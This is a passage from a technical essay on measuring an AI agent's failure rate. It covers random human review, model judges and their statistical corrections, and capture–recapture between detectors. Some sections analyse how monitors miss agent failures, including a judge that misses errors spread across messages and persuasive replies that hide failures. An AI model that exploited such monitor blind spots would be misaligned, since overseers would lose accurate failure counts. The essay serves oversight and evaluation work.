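This figure is a warning sign, but it can be too pessimistic. It is about 270 for the even split of the invented record, although that split is as precise as 620 simple random reviews. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the fact that the judge gathered many of the failures into one small group.

### Failures too rare to find

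Random review works poorly for rare disasters. If a share p of sessions are disasters, the chance of seeing none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The result is the rule of three: after n reviews without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately

3 ÷ n

Five hundred clean reviews therefore give an upper bound of 0.6%. To show that fewer than one session in 10,000 ends in a disaster, the operator needs about 30,000 clean reviews, nearly a third of the sessions in the invented record. A single disaster among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Even a good agent, with a true rate of one disaster in 100,000 sessions, would have about a 26% chance of at least one disaster in 30,000 sessions, and so of missing the target.

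The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only a share Se, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × Se). Mohl and colleagues allowed for missed violations when they calculated how many clean transcripts would rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. Perfect reviewers would need about 60, but the team assumed that people catch 80% of violations, which raised the number to 75. At the same catch rate, a bound of one in 10,000 requires 37,500 clean reviews.

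Meta has the same difficulty when it estimates how much content on Facebook and Instagram breaks its rules. For common violations it publishes a range, but for some rare ones its reviewers find too few examples, so it publishes only an upper limit. An operator is more likely to learn of failures this rare from user reports than from a random sample.

### Sessions that fail together

Failures often come in groups. An agent that misreads one company's date format will probably misread it every time that company books a trip. If reviewers choose users at random and read several sessions from each, the later sessions add less information than the first. With n sessions in all, m from each user and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of one user's sessions, the sample is worth only

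n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent sessions. Suppose the reviewers of the invented record read ten sessions from each of 50 users, and the correlation is 0.2. Their 500 reviews are worth about 179 independent ones, and the interval around 4% widens to roughly 2% to 8%.

Drawing individual sessions from the full list avoids this loss if the operator only wants that quarter's failure rate. The problem returns when the operator uses the result to predict the next quarter's rate. If one customer's scheduled job supplied a third of the traffic and that customer leaves, the old rate may no longer apply, no matter how many of the job's sessions the experts read.

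Clustering especially weakens claims about rare failures. Suppose 30,000 clean reviews cover 300 tasks, each repeated 100 times. If each task either always works or always fails, the reviewers have checked only 300 distinct cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of one in 10,000. Research datasets often contain this kind of repetition. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in multi-agent systems, describes a dataset with 5,169 traces from only 637 prompts. Mohl and colleagues treated their transcripts as independent when they calculated sample sizes, although a flaw in a task can appear in every transcript of that task.

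Estimates from different days can also be correlated. Pinterest averages its daily estimates over a week to reduce noise, but Dobi and colleagues note that when the mix of content shifts or the labelling drifts, this average is less precise than an average of seven independent estimates.

### What it costs to read a session

For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on the errors that judges flag, annotators needed about 20 minutes for each customer-service session and 30 minutes for each data-analysis session with code. *MAADBench* compares the labelling costs of other datasets and puts one at 27.5 minutes per trace and another at 115. The larger figure covers five people, an annotator who spends 35 minutes on the trace and four others who each check it for 20 minutes. At the $20 an hour that *MAADBench* assumes, the reviews discussed above would cost:

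| Time per session | 500 reviews | 30,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (*Counsel*, customer service) | 167 hours, $3,300 | 10,000 hours, $200,000 |
| 27.5 minutes (*MAADBench*, dataset of 184 traces) | 229 hours, $4,600 | 13,750 hours, $275,000 |
| 115 minutes (*MAADBench*, five people per trace) | 958 hours, $19,200 | 57,500 hours, $1.15 million |

Most companies that run 100,000 sessions can afford a quarterly review of 500. At 20 minutes each, the review takes one person about a month. Cost becomes a serious objection when the operator wants a tight bound on the rate of rare failures or a separate failure rate for each type of user.

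Specialists charge far more than $20 an hour, and their work can be slow even when the items are short. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of research papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. Reviewers of agent sessions may also need time to check outcomes outside the log.

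Some sessions are too long for anyone to read in full. Mohl and colleagues cite agent evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens, or word fragments, on a single task. Researchers increasingly use a model to prepare the material. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 coding-agent sessions containing more than 63,000 steps. The team judged purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the annotations. Two people then read each failed session in full and settled the labels. A draft saves time, but a reviewer who starts from one may overlook the same failures the model missed.

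*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversaw their agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. Spot checks aren't random if developers look where they expect trouble. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* recommends including some random traces in every batch a team reads, because a batch chosen by an automatic classifier favours problems the classifier can already find.

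The large content platforms have more settled routines. At Meta, people review the sampled content by hand. Two reviewers may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Pinterest also used to rely on human reviewers, but could afford such studies only monthly or quarterly. A model now labels the daily samples at about 95% lower cost per thousand labels, and people check a random subset of its labels. Pinterest can therefore afford much larger samples, but the model's errors now affect the estimate.

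### Sessions that nobody may read

Privacy can prevent a truly random draw. Meta's figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but they leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Agent sessions are often closer to private conversations than to public posts, and may contain a patient's symptoms, a company's payroll or an unsigned contract.

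A session that reviewers may not open has no chance of being selected, and weighting the sessions they do review can't correct for its absence. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 sessions in the invented record belong to customers whose contracts forbid human review, and these sessions fail more often because they involve complicated legal work. They contain 1,200 of the 4,000 failures, a rate of 6%, while the other 80,000 sessions contain 2,800, a rate of 3.5%. A random draw from the sessions that reviewers may read would give an estimate of about 3.5%, and reviewing more of them would make the operator more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to the true overall rate of 4%.

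The operator could ask customers for permission to read a random selection of their sessions, but those who agree may use the agent for less sensitive and easier work. Software could remove names, dates and account numbers before review, but a reviewer might then not notice that the agent had booked the wrong date or paid the wrong account. Some customers might let their own staff review a random selection and give the operator only the failure counts. Those reviewers would know what the user wanted, but they would have to apply the operator's definition of failure for the counts to be comparable.

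## The case for letting a model judge every session and correcting the count

A human review of 500 sessions gives one failure rate for a whole quarter. It can't show whether the agent got worse on a particular day, or whether it fails more often with refunds than with bookings. A model judge can read all 100,000 sessions in the invented record, and Pinterest's experience suggests that labels from a model cost a small fraction of what human labels cost. With that many sessions, the standard error of the judge's apparent rate is 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for the failure rate from 500 random human reviews. A judge may also be able to read sessions that contracts bar human reviewers from seeing, although nobody could then check its verdicts on them.

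The judge makes many mistakes. In the invented record, it misses 1,600 failures and marks 1,920 sound sessions as failures. Supporters of the method reply that the operator wants a total, which can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. If the operator knows how often the judge errs in each direction, they can use arithmetic to correct the count.

### Solving for the true failure rate

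The earlier formula for the apparent rate relates it to the true failure rate p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

apparent rate = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

The last term, 1 − Sp, is the share of sessions the judge would mark even if the agent never failed. Subtracting it from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the true rate:

p = (apparent rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

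This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 in a paper on medical screening tests. In the invented record, the apparent rate is 4.32%, the sensitivity is 60% and the specificity is 98%, so the estimate is 0.0232 ÷ 0.58, or exactly 4%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the judge's chance of marking a failed session minus its chance of marking a sound one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks sessions at random. The formula divides by J, so any error in the numerator grows as the judge gets worse. The error is multiplied by 1.7 when J is 0.58 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

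The formula returns the right answer only if the operator has the right error rates. Small mistakes about specificity do the most damage:

| Sensitivity the operator believes | Specificity the operator believes | Estimated failure rate in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 97% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 99% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 98% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 98% | 3.4% |

Misjudging specificity by one point moves the estimated failure rate by about 1.7 points, which is more than the effect of misjudging sensitivity by ten points (less than one point). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio between the two effects depends on how common failures are. When 4% of sessions fail, 24 sessions succeed for every one that fails, so a small error in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate 24 times as much as an equally small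 error in sensitivity.

If the operator believed the specificity was 95%, the formula would return a failure rate of −1.2%. Negative rates can occur with real data too. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a judge to check whether the films, toys and businesses that four language models recommended were in a catalogue. The judge rejected between 0.6% and 2.7% of the films, depending on the model. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimated rate of missing films was negative for three of the four models.

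Ravikumar blames the small number of labels, since only three of the hand-checked films were missing from the catalogue. The published error figures also imply a more direct cause, which is that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 hand-checked films that were in the catalogue. That one error made the correction useless because it gave a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than the uncorrected rate for three of the models. For toys, where about half of the hand-checked titles were missing, the correction gave plausible results, changing the range across models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

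### What it takes to measure the judge

An operator can estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which consists of sessions that have both a judge's verdict and a trusted human label. Five hundred random sessions from the invented record would contain about 20 failures, and the judge would mark about 12 of them. That gives an estimated detection rate of 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 39% to 78%. Using the ends of that interval to correct the count would give a failure rate of 6.3% or 3.1%, respectively.

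The 500 sessions measure specificity much more precisely, because 480 of them are sound. The judge would wrongly mark about ten of these, which puts its specificity between 96.2% and 98.9%. But the estimate is so sensitive to specificity that it varies from 0.9% to 5.4% over this narrow range alone.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine these sources of uncertainty in one formula. If the judge reads n sessions and marks a share a of them, and the calibration set has m₀ sound sessions and m₁ failures, the standard error is approximately

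√[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the invented record this is 1.30 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity and one-third from uncertainty about the sensitivity. Less than 1% comes from the judge's count, so having the judge read ten times as many sessions would hardly reduce it.

The 500 human labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.88 points. An operator who used them to correct the judge's count would get a less precise estimate than one who ignored the judge, and would need about 1,100 labels to match the precision of the 500 alone.

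Choosing how many failures and how many sound sessions to label reduces the uncertainty a little. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, such as ten sessions of each kind, and then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For the invented record, the best set of 500 would have about 64 failures and 436 sound sessions, with a standard error of 1.19 points. Finding 64 failures by random review would mean reading about 1,600 sessions. The operator could take them from user complaints instead, but those failures may be easier for the judge to detect than the ones users miss, which would make its estimated sensitivity too high.

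Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected count is better than human labels alone, assuming the judge can read an unlimited number of sessions. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 85% when half of all sessions fail, and about 97% when only 4% fail. At that 4% failure rate, a judge that caught just 60% of failures, as in the invented record, would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

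They also measured seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. So whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the task as much as on the judge.

Some operators only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the apparent rate the judge would produce if the agent were exactly at it. For a limit of 5%, the judge in the invented record would mark 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%, of sessions as failures. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, any apparent rate below about 4.8% would show with 95% confidence that the agent was under the limit, and the observed 4.32% would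 pass easily.

With error rates estimated from 500 labels, the apparent rate would have to be below about 3.55%, so the agent would fail the test even though its true rate is 4%. It would need a true rate of about 2.7% to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap" and found it in every practical method they compared. They acknowledge that their test is less powerful than some alternatives, but prefer it because it shows the judge's two error rates explicitly and helps an operator choose a judge.

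### Using the judge to adjust the human count

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. It starts from the judge's rate over all sessions and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated failures in the labelled sample. An improved version called PPI++ can be written as a correction to the human count:

estimate = human failure rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all other sessions − judge's rate in sample)

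The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose the 500 reviewed sessions from the invented record include 25 failures (5%), and the judge marks 27 of the 500 (5.4%). The judge marks 4.32% of all sessions, so the sample probably has a higher failure rate than the full record. The best λ here is about 0.54, which lowers the estimate from 5% to 5 − 0.54 × (5.4 − 4.32), or about 4.4%.

The λ of 0.54 is approximately the difference between the failure rate of the sessions the judge marked (55.6%) and that of the sessions it didn't mark (1.7%). If the judge were useless, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the human count. This is PPI++'s main advantage over the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which becomes very unstable as the judge gets closer to useless.

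Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods mathematically. They proved that with large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ is more precise still, and for yes-or-no verdicts no well-behaved estimator can be more precise without further assumptions. They also describe an efficient estimator that replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the failure rate people found among sessions with that verdict, then averages the results. For yes-or-no verdicts, this estimator is equivalent to PPI++. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, it can be more precise than PPI++ because it doesn't assume that the failure rate changes evenly from one score to the next.

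Their variance formulas give these results for 500 random labels and 100,000 judged sessions:

| Method | Standard error with the invented judge (sensitivity 60%, specificity 98%) | Standard error with a better judge (90%, 99.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.88 points | 0.88 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.30 | 0.46 |
| PPI | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| PPI++ | 0.73 | 0.41 |

With the invented judge, PPI++ makes 500 human reviews as precise as about 730, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts save the operator roughly 230 reviews. At 20 minutes each, that is about 75 hours of reading, which is worthwhile but small for so many verdicts. An operator who can choose which sessions people read would do slightly better with the best stratified split, at 0.64 points. With the better judge, 500 human reviews are as precise as about 2,300, and the choice of method hardly matters.

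Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a random tenth of the human votes as labels, 40 to 50 per pair, and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the 90% interval from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen interval always contained it, but only because the interval was 76 to 96 points wide. The PPI++ interval was 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as it should. The win rates were close to 50%, so the experiment did not test the low failure rates at which specificity matters most.

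Shen and colleagues try to get more from a small calibration set by limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values. Their constrained maximum likelihood method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best fit all the labels and verdicts together, keeping the last two within ranges that the human labels support with 75% probability. On collections of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Also grouping items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

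Those reductions are in mean squared error, so typical errors are about 5% and 16% smaller. The method also allows some bias, which more data will not remove if the ranges are wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the same labels to set the ranges and to make the estimate, as they do in practice.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of the failures in the calibration set, the corrected count will estimate how many failures reviewers would find rather than how many there are.

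### Reusing the labels for a new version

PPI++ is the better choice when people label a fresh random sample every quarter. But automatic judging is appealing because the operator could label sessions once and then use the judge to monitor the agent for months. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is better suited to this. It relies on how often the judge marks failed sessions and sound sessions as failures, and those rates need not change when failures become rarer. PPI++ relies on the share of marked sessions that really failed, which changes with the failure rate.

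Suppose again that failures in the invented record halve to 2,000 while the judge stays equally accurate, so its apparent rate drops to 3.16%. Rogan–Gladen with last quarter's error rates returns (0.0316 − 0.02) ÷ 0.58, or exactly 2%. PPI++ with last quarter's labels returns 4 − 0.54 × 1.16, or about 3.4%, which misses most of the improvement. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

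Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that PPI++ works with another agent's labels only when λ is 1 ÷ J. In the example, 1 ÷ J is 1.72, which gives the correct estimate, 4 − 1.72 × 1.16 = 2%. But this λ turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with the same instability when J is small.

Reusing the calibration also requires the judge to assess the old and new agents equally well. Suppose an update leaves the invented agent with 4,000 failures but makes its closing messages more persuasive, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%. The apparent rate would drop from 4.32% to 3.52%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old calibration would give 2.6%. The operator would believe that the update had removed a third of the failures, when the judge was only missing more of them.

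Fiedler found a real example in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The answer key showed that the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The methods gave very different estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
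|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, a set for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared labels was worse than no correction and ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overstated that model's lead, and the PPI++ interval did not contain the true value either. The same reversal occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

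Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero, but a shared calibration can pass this check and still give a wrong comparison. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been zero for both judges, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires human labels from both models, so reusing a calibration saves less labeling. An operator who wants to track an agent through many updates therefore needs some new labels after each one, at least until several updates have left the judge's error rates unchanged.

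### A judge whose notes never reached the gate

These corrections assume that the operator's count includes what the judge detects. Zhang and colleagues describe a system whose count left out what the judge detected. Their coffee-ordering agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places an order after the customer confirms it. For each generated test conversation, or round, a program chose the type of order, the language (English or Mandarin), whether the customer was anonymous or known, and the number of customer messages (five to nine).

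A judge gave each round a pass or fail for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate then decided whether the round had passed, without using the judge's scores or notes. The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule in the test software.

In the first batch of rounds, human reviewers identified nine patterns of recurring failure, and Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two of them (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). In the next batch, of 100 rounds, the gate passed every round and caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed (0%, with an interval from 0% to 14%). By the paper's numbering, those 100 rounds include all of the first batch, so the two results are not independent. It is also unclear how the gate could have caught two patterns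 in rounds that all passed, unless the two came from the judge's low scores, which the system stored in a separate list.

Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues in a third batch of 160 rounds, run after some repairs to the agent. A second check, which tried to refute these issues, confirmed 85. They included 14 new patterns, several of which were old faults that had returned. The gate had again failed to report them. The "one in five" in the paper's title is a running estimate of about 18% of patterns caught across batches. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude only.

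The judge's notes described far more problems than the gate reported. In one set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Of those notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or cart contents. The judge had no category for such problems and scored 113 of them as brand voice failures. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had given no reply. Another 144 rounds in that set had a reply and a critical note, and the gate passed them all.

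The gate's zero therefore results from how the company connected its software, and is little evidence of what language models can detect. But the 125 notes don't show that the judge was accurate either, because nobody checked how many were right. The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds, while two people who separately labelled a sample of 80 rounds each found defects in fewer than a fifth. If the company had connected the notes to the gate, many of the failures the gate reported might have been false alarms.

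The judge sometimes caught problems visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but it was much weaker when the evidence was spread over several messages. In one type of test, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent may have lost track of the order or changed its price. The final reply can look good on its own, so a judge has to compare it with the earlier messages to notice the error.

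### When the apparent rate is zero

When the apparent failure rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is specificity minus 1, which can't be positive, so the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true failure rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that never reports a failure gives no information about how many failures there are.

This holds because they had no evidence that the gate could detect the defects at all. If its sensitivity is zero and it never raises a false alarm, J is also zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. By contrast, if the judge in the invented record marked none of 100,000 sessions, the operator could infer that failures were very rare, provided the judge's sensitivity was still 60%. An operator who sees a sudden zero should first test that assumption by giving the judge some sessions known to have failed.

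When a gate reports some failures, the correction can be large. Zhang and colleagues take an apparent rate of 10%, a sensitivity between 18% and 22% and a specificity between 95% and 100%. The formula gives a true rate between 29% and 56%, which is three to six times the apparent rate. They call this calculation illustrative because they never measured the specificity, and because their sensitivity is the share of patterns caught, whereas the formula requires the share of individual failures caught.

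The share of failure patterns a judge catches can differ greatly from the share of failed sessions it catches. Suppose it catches two patterns out of nine, but those two account for 60% of all failed sessions. Its sensitivity per session is then 60%, and an apparent rate of 10% with no false alarms implies a true rate of 17%, rather than the 45% you would get from a sensitivity of two in nine. If the patterns it catches are rare, the true rate could instead be above 45%. The gate did worst on the difficult orders that the test program favoured, so Zhang and colleagues expect a smaller undercount in real traffic. They estimate that replacing the illustration with a measurement would take about 200 labelled examples.

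### Giving the judge better rules and more to look at

Defenders of automatic judging can reply that this judge was badly designed, and the study partly supports them. Half of the 30 patterns that people confirmed were in categories missing from the judge's scoring rules, such as keeping track of the cart, asking for confirmation and handling allergies. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding these categories and failing any round that scores low in one of them.

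They also suggest showing the judge the state of the system, such as the cart before and after each message, the open offer and any allergies the customer has mentioned. The judge could then check that the order matches what the customer confirmed without reconstructing the order from the conversation. This would also supply some of the information missing from ordinary agent logs, though the judge still wouldn't know what a user meant by an ambiguous word such as "Thursday".

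Zhang and colleagues present both changes as untested hypotheses. They predict that new categories alone would help the judge label more of its findings correctly but would do little for failures spread over several messages, which also require the state information. They propose checking this by making the changes one at a time and running each new judge on the same human-labelled rounds.

In the invented record, raising the judge's sensitivity from 60% to 90% without changing its specificity would cut the PPI++ standard error from 0.73 to 0.58 points. But more categories also give a judge more chances to raise false alarms. If specificity fell from 98% to 96% at the same time, the standard error would be 0.67 points, and most of the benefit would be gone.

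An operator can test a new judge without paying for new labels because, as Fiedler points out, the old calibration set still works if the new judge is run on it. But the set contains few failures, which makes it hard to tell whether the new judge is better. Suppose it catches 16 of the 20 failures among the 500 labelled sessions, including all 12 that the old judge caught. Measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 80%, but if the two judges were equally good, all four sessions where they differ would still favour the same judge one time in eight. If the operator also rewrote the judge's rules after studying those 20 failures, the 80% would overstate its sensitivity, and the operator would need failures not used in the rewrite to tell whether the new judge was better.

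## The case for comparing several imperfect detectors

The corrections for a judge's errors assume that human labels are correct, but human reviewers miss failures too, and an operator may have no detector accurate enough to check the others against. Supporters of comparing detectors argue that the operator does not need one. If two detectors work independently, the operator can use the number of failures that both catch to estimate how thorough each one is, and so roughly how many failures both missed.

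### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Biologists use this method, known as capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose they mark 100 fish in a lake, and a later catch of 80 fish includes 20 marked ones. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which would be about 400. *Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) explains that the captured animals show how often each attempt missed them, so biologists can estimate how many animals they never caught.

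With failures, suppose the first detector catches A of them, the second catches B, and the overlap is the number that both catch. If the second detector is as likely to catch a failure the first one caught as any other failure, then

overlap ÷ A = B ÷ total failures

and therefore

total failures = A × B ÷ overlap

In the invented record, users reported 200 failures and the judge caught 2,400. Suppose 120 failures are on both lists. The estimated total is then 200 × 2,400 ÷ 120, or 4,000, which is the true total. The two detectors found 2,480 different failures between them, so both missed about 1,520. The operator can also use the overlap to calculate the judge's sensitivity (120 ÷ 200, or 60%) and the reporting probability (120 ÷ 2,400, or 5%) without knowing either in advance. Because the overlap varies by chance, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 3,600 to 4,500.

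The formula works only with confirmed failures. If the operator used all 4,320 sessions the judge marked, instead of the 2,400 that were real failures, the formula would give an estimate of 7,200 failures. Reading every marked session would take 1,440 hours at 20 minutes each, but the operator can read a few hundred at random to estimate what share are real failures.

The operator also has to match the two lists session by session, which is hard if complaints arrive by email without a session number. If a third of the true matches went unrecognised, the overlap would be 80 and the estimate would be 6,000. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) covers the case where each of two inspectors' totals is known, but not the number of defects both found. Its method needs data from several inspected items, whereas capture–recapture can work with one.

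### When two detectors catch the same failures

Users tend to report obvious failures, and a judge may also catch those more easily. Suppose the invented judge still catches 60% of all failures but 90% of the reported ones. The overlap rises to 180 and the estimate falls to about 2,667. The operator would believe that about 250 failures had escaped both detectors, when the true number was 1,580. The 95% interval would also shrink, to between about 2,570 and 2,820, so the wrong estimate would look more precise than the right one.

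Conversely, users notice wrong dates and missing payments that leave no trace in the log, and a judge that reads only the log will miss many of them.

| Share of reported failures the judge catches | Overlap | Estimated failures in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 8,000 |
| 60% | 120 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 180 | 2,667 |

The operator sees only the overlap and can't tell from it which row applies. A workflow can also make the detectors dependent. If staff rerun the judge with closer attention whenever a customer complains, the overlap will grow for reasons unrelated to the number of failures.

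Separating failures by type removes some of the problem. The invented record contains 400 serious failures, of which users report 32%, and 3,600 minor ones, of which they report 2%. If the judge catches 90% of the serious failures and about 57% of the minor ones, it still catches 2,400 in all. Even if the two detectors are independent within each type, they overlap on about 156 failures, and the combined estimate is only 3,080 instead of 4,000. Estimating each type separately gives the correct totals of 400 and 3,600. This works only for differences that the operator has recorded, such as severity.

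A better protection is to use expert review of a random sample as one of the detectors. If experts review 500 random sessions and find 20 failures, of which the judge marked 12, the formula gives 20 × 2,400 ÷ 12, or 4,000 again. Random selection doesn't favour sessions with obvious failures, so it gives the judge no special advantage. But with only 20 failures, the interval runs from about 3,100 to 6,200, and the calculation still misses any failure that neither the experts nor the judge can recognise.

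### Two people reading the same 80 conversations

Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label 80 of the coffee-ordering agent's test rounds. Both worked from the transcripts and the same written guide, without seeing the judge's scores or the gate's verdict. One marked 15 rounds as defective, the other marked nine, and eight rounds were on both lists.

The annotators agreed on 72 of the 80 rounds, or 90%. Most rounds were sound, so two people marking rounds at random at the same rates would have agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, was 0.61, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.83. Kappa does not measure how complete the lists are, because a defect that both annotators miss counts as an agreement.

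The paper does not apply capture–recapture to these counts, but doing so gives an estimate of 15 × 9 ÷ 8, or about 17 defective rounds. The annotators found 16 between them, which suggests there was one more that neither found. Zhang and colleagues regard seven of the eight disagreements as real defects that one annotator missed. Without the eighth, the estimate is 15 or 16, and the annotators found 15.

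The estimate of 17 is probably too low. Even if the annotators were independent, the interval around it extends to about 27, because it depends on only nine rounds. Their independence is also doubtful, because both had the same transcript and the same guide, so both would overlook an order that reached the wrong branch if the transcript didn't mention it. Shared blind spots like this raise the overlap relative to the true total, which makes the estimate a lower bound.

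Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes two reasons a monitoring system misses a failure. The blindness is incidental if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has installed the check. It is structural if no calculation on those signals could distinguish the failure from normal operation. Adding more readers of the same transcripts can help only with incidental blindness. For structural blindness, the operator needs a detector that uses different evidence, such as a shop's own list of orders.

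### How the estimates performed against known totals

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on documents in which they already knew the number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight professionals read each program specification without conferring. The specifications contained 15 to 29 defects. The researchers then formed every possible group of a given size from the readers and compared each group's estimate with the true total.

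The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues also tried to adjust new estimates by the errors observed in earlier inspections, but confirmed from their data that this has serious limits. Conditions were more favorable than an agent's operator can expect, since false alarms could not affect the results and two people had merged duplicate descriptions of the same defect.

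The methods differ in what they allow to vary. The two-detector formula lets one inspector be better than another but assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which some defects are harder than others, with an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, for k inspectors, it is

total = defects found + (defects found by exactly one inspector) × (k − 1) ÷ k

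The jackknife assumes that if many defects were found by only one inspector, many others were probably missed by all of them. For the 80 coffee-ordering rounds, it gives 16 + 8 × 1/2, or 20 defective rounds, compared with 17 from the two-detector formula. Two inspectors are too few to show which assumption fits better.

Later researchers have not agreed on which estimator is best. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, and that the field lacked practical experience with these methods. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), which used data from 73 inspectors, favoured a different family, the "SC" estimators.

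*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found underestimates and proposed splitting the defects into groups before estimating the total. In their experiment, people looked for language errors in a document. Separating the errors that more than 40% of readers had found from the rest brought the estimate closer to the true total, though it was still too low. Separating the errors that only one reader had found made the estimate too high. An operator who does not know the true total cannot tell which split to trust.

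### Estimating accuracy without any trusted labels

Capture–recapture still relies on people to confirm the failures on each list, but latent-class models do not. They treat each session as either failed or sound, with its true class hidden, and use the pattern of the detectors' marks to jointly estimate the failure rate and each detector's sensitivity and specificity.

With two detectors, a session can have marks from both, from only the first, from only the second or from neither. If p is the failure rate, the expected share of sessions with both marks is

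p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

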